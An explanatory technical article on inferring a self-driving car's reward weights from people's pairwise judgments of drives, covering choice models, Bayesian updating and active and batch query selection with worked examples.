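# Learning a self-driving car's reward function from human judgments of safety and comfort

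## What is a driving reward function, and why learn it from comparisons?

A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides, many times a second, where the car should go next and how fast. It looks for the best available drive, meaning the car's path and speed over the next few seconds together with the movements of the traffic around it. The research literature calls this a "trajectory". The reward function is the formula or model that scores each drive, with a higher number for a better one. Engineers in motion planning often use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and look for the lowest value, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

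Engineers can write a driving reward function themselves or infer it from human judgments. To infer it, they show people many pairs of drives, ask which drive in each pair is better, and find a reward function that would explain the answers.

The planner uses the reward at every time step, so a small error in it can affect the whole trip. In Sadigh's doctoral dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), an early source for the comparison method in driving, the planner finds the steering and acceleration that would earn the highest total reward over the next few time steps. The car carries out only the first step, and then the planner repeats the calculation from the new position.

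### Overtaking a slow lorry

Suppose the car comes up behind a slow lorry on a road with two lanes in its direction, while a faster car approaches from behind in the passing lane. The planner can keep the car behind the lorry or move it into the passing lane now. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides overtaking into moving into the passing lane, passing the slower vehicle and moving back. It notes that the planner has to weigh the surrounding vehicles, the state of the target lane and the size of the gap together.

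A scenario consists of the road, the starting positions and the behaviour of the other vehicles. Two drives through the same scenario differ only in what the car itself does, so a person who prefers one is reacting to the car's driving and not to heavier traffic. In Sadigh's comparisons, the other vehicle follows a fixed course. This simplification is noticeable in overtaking, where a real driver in the passing lane might brake or speed up when the car pulls out. Other chapters of her dissertation cover planners that exploit such reactions.

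To score a drive, the reward function needs measurements of it. Each measured property is a feature, and each feature has a weight, the number that multiplies it. The total is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is the drive, Φ₁ is the first feature summed over the drive's time steps, and w₁ is that feature's weight. Newer systems sometimes replace the whole formula with a neural network, but Li and colleagues still describe the weighted sum as the typical form.

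*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) groups the features that published driving systems use. For safety, designers measure the distance to other vehicles or the time to collision (the seconds left before two vehicles meet if both carry on as they are), and add penalties for crashing or leaving the road. For comfort, they penalise strong acceleration, hard braking, sharp steering and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and roughly what a passenger feels as a lurch. Efficiency, or progress, covers speed, elapsed time and distance gained along the route. Many designers add a fourth group for traffic rules.

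The groups overlap. Hard braking is uncomfortable but sometimes prevents a crash, and Abouelazm and colleagues warn that penalizing it can work against safety. Progress also conflicts with safety, since a car takes on risk as soon as it starts moving.

Some invented numbers for the lorry show what the weights do. Each feature below measures something unwelcome on a scale from 0 to 1, so all the weights are negative.

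| Drive | Closeness to other vehicles | Harshness of the ride | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Overtake now | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With weights of −2 on closeness, −1 on harshness and −1 on lost time, staying behind scores −1.1 and overtaking scores −1.2, so the car stays behind. If the weight on lost time changes to −2, the scores become −1.9 and −1.3, and the car overtakes. The choice switches at a lost-time weight of about −1.14. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change the choice, because only their proportions affect which drive scores higher, so Sadigh can restrict the search to weight vectors of length one or less.

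The list of features matters as much as the weights. Sadigh's driving experiments used five:

- closeness to the edge of the road, with a penalty that fades quickly as the distance grows
- position within the lane
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit
- how well the car's heading lines up with the road
- closeness to the other car, with a penalty zone that stretches further ahead of and behind that car than to its sides

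None of the five features measures jerk or braking, so the formula had no weight that could represent a preference for a smooth ride. The system could not have learned that preference, however many questions a person answered. Her work is therefore better evidence about learning safety and efficiency than about learning comfort.

### Setting the weights by hand or from demonstrations

The oldest way to get the weights is for an engineer to choose them, watch what the simulated car does, and adjust them. In the lorry example, an engineer may have a firm view on whether the car should overtake, but hardly anyone has a view on whether lost time deserves −1.1 or −1.2, and the car's behaviour depends on that difference. Abouelazm and colleagues found no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms. Most of the papers they reviewed simply added the terms together without weights, so the balance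 depends on whatever units the designer happened to pick. Li and colleagues report that weights tuned for one task also tend to transfer badly to another.

Hand-written rewards can also fail in odd ways. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) describes a simulated car whose designers rewarded high speed to get it down a highway, but which learned to spin rapidly in circles instead.

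A person can instead take the wheel. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual name for this approach, starts from recorded human driving and searches for the weights under which that driving would have scored well. Sadigh used a version of it to model human drivers. The model assumes that people drive to maximise a reward but do so imperfectly, so that the probability of a drive grows exponentially with its reward:

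P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ))

The algorithm picks the weights w that make the recorded drives most probable. The recordings came from a single driver in simulated traffic, where several automated cars followed precomputed routes.

Each demonstration provides a lot of information about the weights. A recording of someone overtaking a lorry shows when they pulled out, the gap they accepted, how hard they accelerated and when they moved back. But Palan and colleagues observe that the method works best with demonstrations from many different environments, which are hard for people to devise and expensive to set up physically.

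### The case for comparisons

To make a comparison, a person (the rater) watches two drives through the same scenario and says which is better, without doing any driving. The system then adjusts its estimate of the weights, using a choice model that allows for some mistaken or careless answers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning a driving reward this way, and the dissertation gives the argument at greater length.

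The main problem with learning a reward function from demonstrations is that people can show a car how they drive, but not how they want it to drive. Someone might squeeze out in front of a faster car when driving, but intensely dislike the same manoeuvre as a passenger. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an automated car to be less aggressive than they were themselves. If that is right, better recordings will not help, because inverse reinforcement learning would only recover the driver's habits more exactly, and those habits are not what the passenger wants. Comparisons avoid this problem because raters judge the car's behaviour directly.

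Some behaviour is also too difficult for people to demonstrate well. Sadigh and colleagues mention controlling robot arms with many joints and performing aggressive driving manoeuvres. This argument for comparisons is much stronger for the arm than for the car, because plenty of adults can overtake a lorry competently. For everyday driving, the main reason to use comparisons must therefore be that people's driving habits differ from how they want a car to drive.

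Instead of asking for comparisons, a system could show a person one drive and ask how safe it was from 1 to 10. Sadigh says that people find it difficult to attach precise numbers to a manoeuvre, and that "is this one more safe or less safe than that one?" is an easier question. This is plausible, since one rater's 7 may be another's 5, and a rater's own 7 may drift over an afternoon. But Sadigh's dissertation doesn't measure this difficulty. Its experiments on comparisons test different ways of choosing the questions, and none of them tests comparisons against numerical ratings.

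Comparisons are also easier to collect for situations that almost never appear in recorded traffic, including dilemmas in which both options are bad. A simulator can produce these situations, and a rater only has to watch them, whereas collecting demonstrations would require someone to drive through each one.

### One bit at a time

A choice between two drives is easy to make, but it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. Suppose a rater considering the lorry scenario prefers to stay behind. Even if the other two weights were already known and the rater never made mistakes, this choice would show only that the weight on lost time is less than 1.14. The true weight could be 1.1 or close to zero.

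Learning the weights precisely takes many comparisons. Ten answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Spread evenly over five weights, that is enough to place each weight in one of four ranges, and only if every question halves the remaining possibilities. The system learns little when the two drives are nearly the same, or when one is so bad that the answer is predictable. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, similarly notes that pairs that reveal no real trade-off, for example between comfort and safety, may improve current driving models only moderately.

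Palan and colleagues describe comparisons as more accurate than demonstrations but less informative, and they propose using both. Their method uses a few demonstrations to find the rough region where the weights lie, then asks for comparisons to refine the estimate. They tested it with 15 people who were training a physical robot arm to reach for things. The participants rated the combined method as better at learning what they wanted than demonstrations alone, and preferred using it. This result supports adding comparisons to demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence for replacing demonstrations with comparisons. People also find a robot arm awkward to steer, which puts demonstrations at a disadvantage they would not have in a car.

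### Three open questions

Even if raters' answers were cheap to collect and accurate, it would be unclear how much a planner should rely on the weights learned from them. The weights may not carry over to new situations, since raters see only dozens or hundreds of scenarios and the planner applies the weights to every road it meets. Sadigh and colleagues warn that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and drives used in training. There may also be no single best set of weights. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest that the best weights could vary with the context or the type of manoeuvre. Lost time, for example, should plausibly count for less outside a school than on an empty motorway. If the best weights do vary, the problem lies in using a fixed weighted sum, and collecting more answers from raters would not fix it.

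It also matters whose judgments the weights express. When the car pulls out, its passengers save time, but the driver behind has to brake. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among the people with a stake in how such a car drives, and they expect the right balance to differ between regions. A panel of raters who imagine themselves in the back seat represents only the passengers. In Sadigh's study with human participants, most people ended up with very similar weights, which she attributes to the limits of her features and simulator.

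Finally, safety may not belong among the weights, because a weighted sum lets the car trade it for other gains. With the first set of weights above, the car will accept an extra 0.1 of closeness whenever that saves more than 0.2 of lost time, however small the gap already is, unless the closeness feature rises steeply enough as the gap shrinks to prevent it. Li and colleagues report that a planner trained on several objectives can put its total reward ahead of safety. *Balancing Progress and Safety*, a paper from 2025, keeps the weighted sum but arranges safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules in levels of priority. Other designers impose a safety limit that the planner may not cross for any reward. Raters would then still influence how the car overtakes, but only among the drives that keep a safe distance.

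## How do a person's answers become weights?

Sadigh and colleagues estimate how plausible each possible set of weights is, and update that estimate each time the rater picks one of two drives. Sets of weights that made the pick likely become more plausible, and the rest become less so. The update requires a way to describe how the two drives differ, a formula for the probability that a rater with given weights picks one of them, and an initial estimate of how plausible each set is.

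### The difference between two drives

In compact notation, the reward of a drive is w·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists its feature totals. For two drives A and B through the same scenario, the gap in reward is

R(A) − R(B) = w·φ, where φ = Φ(A) − Φ(B)

The road, the traffic and several seconds of movement therefore affect the calculation only through φ, which has one number per feature. If the two drives have the same total on some feature, that feature's entry in φ is zero, and the rater's answer gives no direct information about its weight.

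In Sadigh's driving simulator each drive lasts five time steps, and φ has one entry for each of the five features introduced earlier. The simulator computes them at every time step as follows:

| Feature | What the simulator computes |
|---|---|
| Road edge | c₁·exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance to the edge of the road |
| Lane | the same kind of curve, where d is the distance to the middle of the lane |
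| Speed | (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit |
| Heading | the product of the car's heading and the direction of the road |
| Other car | a bell-shaped bump around the other car, stretched along that car's heading |

The constants c₁ and c₂ set the height of the curve and how fast it falls away.

### The chance of each answer

If raters never made mistakes, they would pick A whenever w·φ is above zero. A system built on that rule would be fragile, because one careless click would rule out the true weights for good. Sadigh and colleagues instead give each answer a probability:

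P(A | w) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ))

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R(A)) gives the second form, which is the logistic choice model. When the two rewards are equal, the chance of picking A is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 when A's reward is higher by 1, to 0.88 at 2 and to 0.98 at 4. The formula has the same exponential form as the one for learning from demonstrations, except that the person now chooses between two drives instead of among every drive the car could make.

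Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. It can be derived by assuming that the rater perceives the reward of each drive with a separate random error and picks the drive whose reward seems higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) traces this interpretation to the choice theorists Luce and McFadden. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) also uses the probit model, which assumes normally distributed errors. The two models give similar probabilities when the two rewards are close, but when a set of weights rates one drive far above the other, a surprising answer counts more heavily against those weights under the probit model.

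### One answer and two hypotheses

In this example, each drive is scored on three features, clearance, smoothness and progress, from 0 to 1, with higher being better. Drive A scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.3) and drive B scores (0.5, 0.4, 0.9), so A leaves more room and is smoother, but B gets further along the road. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives φ = (0.4, 0.4, −0.6).

Suppose a rater is either careful, with weights (2, 1, 1), or hurried, with weights (1, 1, 3). Before the rater answers any questions, each possibility has probability 1/2.

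| Hypothesis | Reward of A | Reward of B | w·φ | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Hurried | 2.6 | 3.6 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The rater picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under that hypothesis, which gives about 0.32 for "careful" and 0.13 for "hurried". Dividing both by their sum makes them add up to one and raises the probability of "careful" from 0.50 to about 0.71. If the rater had picked B, the probability of "careful" would have dropped to about 0.33.

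The next update starts from 0.71. If the rater sees a different pair with the same φ and again picks the roomier drive, "careful" rises to 0.85. If the rater picks the faster drive instead, "careful" falls to 0.54. That is still slightly above its value before the first answer, because a careful rater is closer to indifferent about this trade-off than a hurried one and so is more likely to give two conflicting answers.

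In general form, the update is

p(w | answer) ∝ p(w) · P(answer | w)

Multiplying the chances together like this is only valid if the answers are independent once the weights are fixed, an assumption Bıyık states. Showing one person the same two clips twice would probably violate this assumption, because the rater would remember the first answer and repeat it. The system would then count one opinion as two pieces of evidence.

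### From two hypotheses to a ball of weights

A real system considers far more than two weight vectors. Sadigh starts by treating every weight vector of length one or less as equally plausible. This belief before any answers is called a uniform prior over the unit ball. The ball would be a disc with two features and a solid sphere with three, and in the driving simulator it has five dimensions. The same update as before then applies to every point in the ball.

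Each comparison cuts the ball with a flat plane through its centre. For weights on the plane, w·φ is zero, so a rater with those weights would be indifferent between the two drives. When the rater picks A, the weights on B's side become less plausible, and those furthest from the plane lose the most plausibility. A comparison with a different φ cuts at a different angle. After many well-placed cuts, most of the plausibility lies in a narrow cone of directions. Where the cuts fall depends on which drives the system shows, and choosing those drives is a separate problem.

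After a few answers, no simple formula describes the resulting distribution, so Sadigh draws samples from it. Her sampler, an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, moves through the ball and visits points in proportion to their plausibility. It uses only the plausibility of one point relative to another, so the program can skip the division that made the probabilities add up to one in the example. The logistic model also keeps the distribution log-concave, so there are no separate peaks where the sampler could get stuck. Sadigh then averages the weights to get a single reward function.

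In practice she also replaces the logistic curve with a cruder one:

min(1, exp(I·w·φ)), where I is +1 if the rater picked A and −1 if the rater picked B

All weights that favour the chosen drive keep their full plausibility, and the others lose more the more strongly they favour the rejected drive. In the two-rater example, the careful hypothesis would keep a factor of 1 and the hurried one a factor of about 0.37, which puts "careful" at 0.73 instead of 0.71. The cruder curve makes sampling faster because its highest value is always at w = 0, so the sampler can start there without searching for the peak.

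Sadigh tested the procedure on a simulated rater whose hidden weights she had chosen. She measured the average cosine of the angle between the plausible weights and the hidden ones, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when all the plausible weights point the same way as the hidden ones. After 200 answers, the distributions for the five weights had settled close to the true values. They favoured staying on the road and in the lane, put a lot of weight on keeping the car's heading in line with the road, and only slightly favoured keeping to the speed limit. This is good evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show whether they hold for people, because the simulated rater judged drives by exactly the five features the system was fitting. Sadigh ran a separate study with human participants.

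### Direction and length

The cosine measure ignores the length of the weight vector, which, as in the lorry example, has no effect on the planner's choice.

The rewards have no natural zero either. Adding 100 to the reward of every drive doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so it doesn't change the chance of any answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, makes the same point about reward models for chatbots. The 2.9 for drive A above therefore has no meaning by itself. The rater could consider both drives dangerous and still pick A, and the system would learn nothing about the danger.

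Length matters in a different place, the predicted chance of each answer. The longer the vector, the more predictable the rater's choices. The example shows how much this affects the update:

| Length of the weight vectors | Careful rater picks A | Hurried rater picks A | "Careful" after the answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to length one | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| As in the example | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
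| Three times as long | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The direction of w represents what the rater wants, and its length represents how consistently the rater's answers follow from those preferences. A rater with a long w nearly always picks the drive with the higher reward, while a rater with a very short w picks almost at random.

Bıyık represents a rater's consistency with a separate number, the rationality coefficient β, which multiplies the reward. The chance of picking A then depends on β·w·φ, and answers alone can't distinguish a rater with large weights and a low β from one with small weights and a high β, so one of the two has to be fixed. The basic logistic formula fixes β implicitly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that this formula corresponds to random error with a scale of exactly 1, which leaves only the length of w to express consistency.

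People seem to differ a lot in consistency. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed a set of perceptual comparisons and found that some evaluators' choices responded up to six times as steeply as others' to the same difference. The task was not driving, but there is little reason to expect driving raters to be equally consistent.

Because the length of the weight vector affects the chance of an error, Sadigh's unit ball also limits how consistent a rater can be in the model. With weights of length one or less, the reward gap can't exceed the length of φ. In the example, φ has a length of about 0.82, so no weights in the ball give more than a 0.70 chance of picking A, even for a rater who would pick it every time. Measuring the features in smaller units would make φ longer and relax the limit, so the choice of units is also an assumption about how often people err.

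The cruder update makes the length of the weight vector even less informative about how reliable the rater was. However consistent the answers are, a longer vector can never become more plausible than a shorter one in the same direction, because agreeing with an answer only multiplies a vector's plausibility by 1. The weights that Sadigh's practical system learns are therefore best read as a direction.

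### What the model takes for granted

The update assumes that the rater has one fixed set of weights. Suppose someone answers as the careful rater half the time and as the hurried one otherwise, perhaps depending on whether there is a child in the car. That person picks drive A about 46% of the time. Under the model, this rate implies that the rater is nearly indifferent between the two drives, even though the rater has a clear preference on every occasion. Bıyık develops extensions for preferences that shift with what has just happened on the road. Pooling answers from several people with different weights causes a similar problem.

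The features also have to capture what the rater reacts to. In the simulator, driving 10 km/h below the limit gets the same score as driving 10 km/h above it, so no set of weights can describe someone who minds speeding more than driving too slowly. Adding up the features over time also hides differences. A drive with a closeness of 0.8 for one step and 0.1 for the other four has the same total as a drive with a steady 0.24, though most passengers would remember the first as a near miss. Bıyık's formulation allows features of the whole drive, such as the smallest distance to another car, which would differ between these two drives.

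Omitting a feature does more harm than measuring it crudely, because the system attributes the missing feature's effect to whichever listed features vary with it. Suppose the designer had left smoothness out of the two-rater example, and the rater picked A only because it was smoother. An update based on just clearance and progress would raise "careful" to 0.74, slightly more than with the full list. The planner would then keep larger gaps for someone who only wanted gentler braking, and the designer could not detect the mistake from that answer.

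Sadigh acknowledges in a later chapter that designers may miss a feature, or that the true reward may not be a weighted sum at all, in which case learning may never find it. To estimate how far off a learned reward is, she collected 100 comparisons from a person and assumed the answers were free of error, so every contradiction counted against the reward. In the choice model, a contradiction is instead treated as the rater's error. A single unexpected answer fits both explanations equally well, so researchers have to decide between them on grounds outside the data.

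Finally, the model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the gap in reward. This implies that a rater who chooses two drives equally often finds them about equally good. Xing points out that an even split can also arise when one drive is much better but the difference is hard to see. In a driving clip, the decisive detail might be a car closing in from behind at the edge of the picture. Xing's model multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor, and only their product can be estimated from the observed choices. If attention is the same for every pair, the factor changes the length of the estimated weight vector but not its direction.

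The fitted rewards can rank options in the wrong order once raters' attention varies between pairs. Xing constructs an example with three options in which most raters choose correctly in every pair, but the fitted rewards put the second-best option first. Raters in this example notice the difference between the second-best and the worst option ten times as readily as the difference between the best and the worst, so the second-best option's win over the worst looks far more decisive than the best option's win over it.

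The same distortion could affect driving weights. If raters picked up differences in smoothness only half as strongly as differences in clearance or progress, the system would infer weights of (2, 0.5, 1) for the careful rater instead of (2, 1, 1). That changes the proportions between the weights, and more answers of the same kind would make the system more certain of the wrong weights. Recording how long each rater takes to decide may help, since response times in Xing's perceptual data carried information about the size of the gap that single choices did not.

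## How does the system choose which drives to compare?

Each pair of drives divides the possible reward weights into those that favor one drive and those that favor the other. If one drive ends in a ditch and the other doesn't, almost all plausible weights favor the same drive, so the answer reveals little. Active learning avoids such pairs by choosing each comparison based on how much its answer will probably reveal about the weights, given all the answers so far.

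### Volume removal

Sadigh chooses the pair that rules out the most weight vectors, whichever answer comes back. The "volume" is the total plausibility of all the weight vectors in the ball. When an answer arrives, each weight vector keeps a fraction of its plausibility, equal to the probability it gave that answer, and loses the rest. The system can't know in advance which drive the rater will pick, so it works out the average loss for both answers and scores the pair by the smaller one:

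score = min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

E is the average over the weights, counting each in proportion to its current plausibility. The probabilities of the two answers add up to one, so the average loss after answer A equals the predicted chance of answer B, and vice versa. The score is therefore the predicted chance of the less likely answer. It is close to zero for the drive into the ditch and reaches its maximum of 0.50 when both answers are equally likely.

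Sadigh's program generates both drives from scratch, along with the scenario. It can vary the starting positions, the other car's movements, and the self-driving car's steering and acceleration at each of five time steps. The steering and acceleration values alone come to 20 numbers across the two drives. The only constraints are that both drives share one scenario and follow the simulated car's laws of motion. The program estimates the averages in the formula from sampled weight vectors, which makes the score a smooth function of all these numbers. It then adjusts the numbers to raise the score until no small change improves it.

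Each question is chosen only for the volume it is expected to remove, so a strategy that planned a whole series of questions could in principle do much better. Sadigh proves a limit on how much better. With ln(1/ε) times as many questions, her method removes at least 1 − ε times the volume that the best strategy removes. For example, if the best strategy uses 20 questions, hers removes at least 95% as much volume with about 60. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes less volume on average the later it comes.

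The theorem does not account for the error from sampling the weights. It assumes that the search always finds the best pair, although a search by small adjustments can stop at a pair that is only better than its neighbours. It also assumes that raters err exactly as the logistic choice model predicts. Sadigh adds that even the best available pair may remove very little, because the theorem only compares her method with other ways of using the same drives.

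### The 2017 simulation

Sadigh compared the method with two alternatives. One picked a random scenario, drew two weight vectors from the current distribution, and showed the best drive under each, without optimising the question. The other used the volume-removal score to choose from a sampled set of ready-made questions instead of composing new ones.

The rater was the simulated one from the earlier test, and Sadigh again tracked progress with the average cosine between the plausible and the hidden weights, now usually called the alignment measure:

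m = E[ w·w_true / (|w| |w_true|) ]

Her method scored higher than both the version that did not optimise its questions (t(1999) = 122.4) and the ready-made set (t(1999) = 35.4; paired t-tests, p < 0.0001 for both). The large t values mean that the advantage was very consistent over 2,000 paired measurements, but they don't measure how many questions the method would save a person.

Composing drives from scratch beat searching a fixed set because the space of possible drives is hard to cover with samples. When Sadigh let the algorithms pick the feature differences φ directly, without producing drives to match, this advantage disappeared, since five feature differences are easy to cover with samples. Choosing questions actively still helped.

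She also ran a study in which people answered ten questions each and then rated drives on a seven-point scale. They preferred the drive produced by their learned weights to drives from altered weights. Most participants ended up with similar weights, perhaps partly because everyone's estimate began from the same reference distribution and ten answers can shift it only a limited amount.

Unlike a simulated rater, a person can't tell two drives apart when they are too similar. The simulation couldn't show how much this matters.

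### Two identical drives get the top score

In the earlier example, the careful rater picks drive A with probability 0.65 and the hurried rater picks it with probability 0.27. If both raters are equally plausible, the predicted chance of A is about 0.46 and the chance of B about 0.54, so the pair scores 0.46. If the system instead shows drive A twice, both raters choose at random and each answer has a chance of 0.50. The pair then gets the highest possible score, 0.50, even though the system learns nothing from the answer.

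Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that no question can score higher under volume removal than a pair of identical drives. They conclude that the method works in practice only because its imperfect search usually stops at some other pair first, which means that a better optimiser would make the questions worse.

Pairs that are merely similar cause trouble too. Their example is a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal splits the range in half, so the user has to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would be very informative, but only if the user could tell those speeds apart.

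This flaw depends on the logistic formula. In practice, Sadigh updates the weights with a cruder curve, under which a weight vector becomes less plausible only if it favoured the rejected drive. If the program also scores questions with that curve, a pair of identical drives removes nothing and scores zero, while the pair A and B scores about 0.23. But her theorem assumes the logistic formula, so its guarantee doesn't cover this version.

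### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace the score with the information that the system expects to gain about the weights:

gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The second is the rater's own uncertainty, averaged over the plausible weights. A question scores well when the system can't predict the answer but the rater would answer with confidence, whichever of the plausible weights are theirs.

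The example in the table also includes two drives that differ more sharply. Drive C scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) on clearance, smoothness and progress, and drive D scores (0.1, 0.2, 1.0).

| Pair | Careful rater picks the first drive | Hurried rater picks the first drive | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.11 bits |
| A and A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
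| C and D | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.25 bits |

Volume removal gives a useless question, which compares two identical drives, the same score as the most useful one. The new score subtracts the rater's average uncertainty about the answer from the system's uncertainty. For drives A and B, these are 0.889 and 0.995 bits, so the score is about 0.11. For the identical drives, both are 1 bit, so the score is 0. The new score takes about as much computation as volume removal.

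Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria using 100 simulated raters with random weights, whose errors followed the choice model. In the driving task, the reward had four features, similar to Sadigh's but without the road edge. Information gain needed fewer questions than volume removal to learn the weights, in driving and in three other tasks. The simulated raters also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on. But they gave only slightly fewer than when the system picked pairs at random, so the difference seems to come more from volume removal selecting unusually hard questions than from information gain selecting unusually easy ones.

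The simulations also included a third answer, "about equal", which becomes likely when the gap in reward falls below a threshold. At the threshold used, this answer has a 46% chance when the drives are identical. With this option, identical drives no longer get the top score under volume removal, and learning improved under both criteria.

Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated driving and about a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a robot arm. For each task, participants saw 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in shuffled order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005), and in driving they less often saw no difference between the two drives (p < 0.05). When they compared the best drive under each set of learned weights, they tended to prefer the one based on the information-gain weights. Participants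 began by ranking the features in plain language, to make their answers more consistent. This may have led them to judge drives by the features in the model, making both methods look better than they otherwise would.

The criterion also suggests when to stop. Each question carries a penalty for demands such as the rater's time, and the system stops when no remaining question would bring enough information to outweigh its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues (2019) gave a proof that this rule is optimal and claimed a guarantee for information gain like the one Sadigh gave for volume removal. But Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write that no guarantee for information gain is known, and Bıyık is a co-author of both papers. The 2019 proof seems to fall short because it treats the questions as a fixed set, but the system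 picks each one after seeing the previous answers, and one answer can make another question more informative. The proof of the stopping rule relies on the same step, so the rule is probably best treated as a sensible heuristic.

### Ten questions at a time

Choosing questions one at a time is slow because the program has to resample the weights and search for a new pair after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured an average of 79.2 seconds per question in the driving task. At that rate, someone answering 150 questions would spend more than three hours waiting.

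The system chooses ten questions at once from a pool of 500,000 ready-made pairs. This took 5.3 to 5.7 seconds per question, or about 14 minutes for all 150. The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near copies of one another, so using them would be almost like asking the rater one question ten times. The best selection method, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs. It finds the two whose feature differences are most alike, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

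*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) scores questions by information gain instead and introduces a better way to balance that score against variety. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that gives varied sets higher probability. For two questions, the model multiplies a value based on their information gains by a factor that shrinks to zero as their feature differences become identical. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten questions from 200, too many for a program to check, so the program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the overall value most. With simulated raters who never erred, this method beat the other batch methods in driving and in three of the four other tasks. It took about 3 seconds per driving question, compared with 36.4 seconds for choosing questions one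 at a time.

Choosing questions in batches takes more questions overall, because the system chooses the tenth question in a batch before it has the answers to the first nine. Bıyık and Sadigh's guarantee for successive elimination allows ten times as many questions as the one for choosing questions singly. That guarantee is very pessimistic, since it assumes that nine questions in every batch contribute nothing. In an artificial test where the features could take any combination of values, choosing one question at a time did need the fewest questions.

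The timings favour batches somewhat unfairly, as both papers acknowledge, because the one-at-a-time method composed its drives from scratch while the batch methods picked from an existing pool. But even with a shared pool, a batch method should still be much faster, because it would sample the weights and score the pairs once for every ten questions instead of ten times. Composing questions from scratch also led to poor learning in two of the other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object, apparently because the search got stuck. This weakens Sadigh's 2017 case for composing questions, at least when a pool of half a million is available.

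Both papers also describe a study in which ten people each answered 150 driving questions. After about 70 answers, the learned weights produced what the researchers considered safe and sensible driving. In that demonstration the speed was fixed and the system chose only the steering, so a car that also has to decide when to brake would probably need more than 70 answers.

### Learning the behaviour instead of the weights

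All these criteria, and the alignment measure, treat the exact weights as the goal, but a planner only needs weights that lead to the right drive. In the lorry example, lost-time weights of −1.1 and −1.2 give an alignment of 0.999, yet the car stays behind the lorry at −1.1 and overtakes at −1.2. Lost-time weights of −1.2 and −4 give an alignment of 0.84, and the car overtakes with both. A question that separates −1.2 from −4 would therefore provide a lot of information about the weights without changing this manoeuvre.

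The measure also varies between papers. Sadigh averages the cosines between the sampled weight vectors and the true one, while the batch papers average the vectors first and then take one cosine. If half the samples lie 60 degrees to one side of the true direction and half lie 60 degrees to the other, the first calculation gives 0.5 and the second gives 1. Biyik and colleagues mention other drawbacks, and in 2024 they added a second test of how well the learned reward predicts answers to questions that were not used to learn it.

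Ellis and colleagues build the behaviour into the choice of question:

score = E_answer[ E_{w, w′}[ f(w, w′) ] ]

Here w and w′ are two weight vectors drawn at random from those still plausible after the answer, and f measures how similarly they behave. The designer chooses f, which could measure, for instance, whether the two vectors predict the same answers or rank a set of drives in the same order. The best question is the one that makes the remaining plausible vectors most similar by this measure. The system can't measure how similar they are to the true weights, but the true weights should be among them, so it uses their similarity to each other as a proxy.

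Suppose f is 0 when the two weight vectors choose the same drives and −1 when they don't. Before any question, two random draws from the careful and hurried hypotheses disagree half the time. Asking about A and B lowers the expected rate of disagreement to 43%, and asking about C and D lowers it to 34%. But if the careful and hurried weights led to the same driving on every road the car would use, f would always be 0 and the system would have no reason to ask about the difference.

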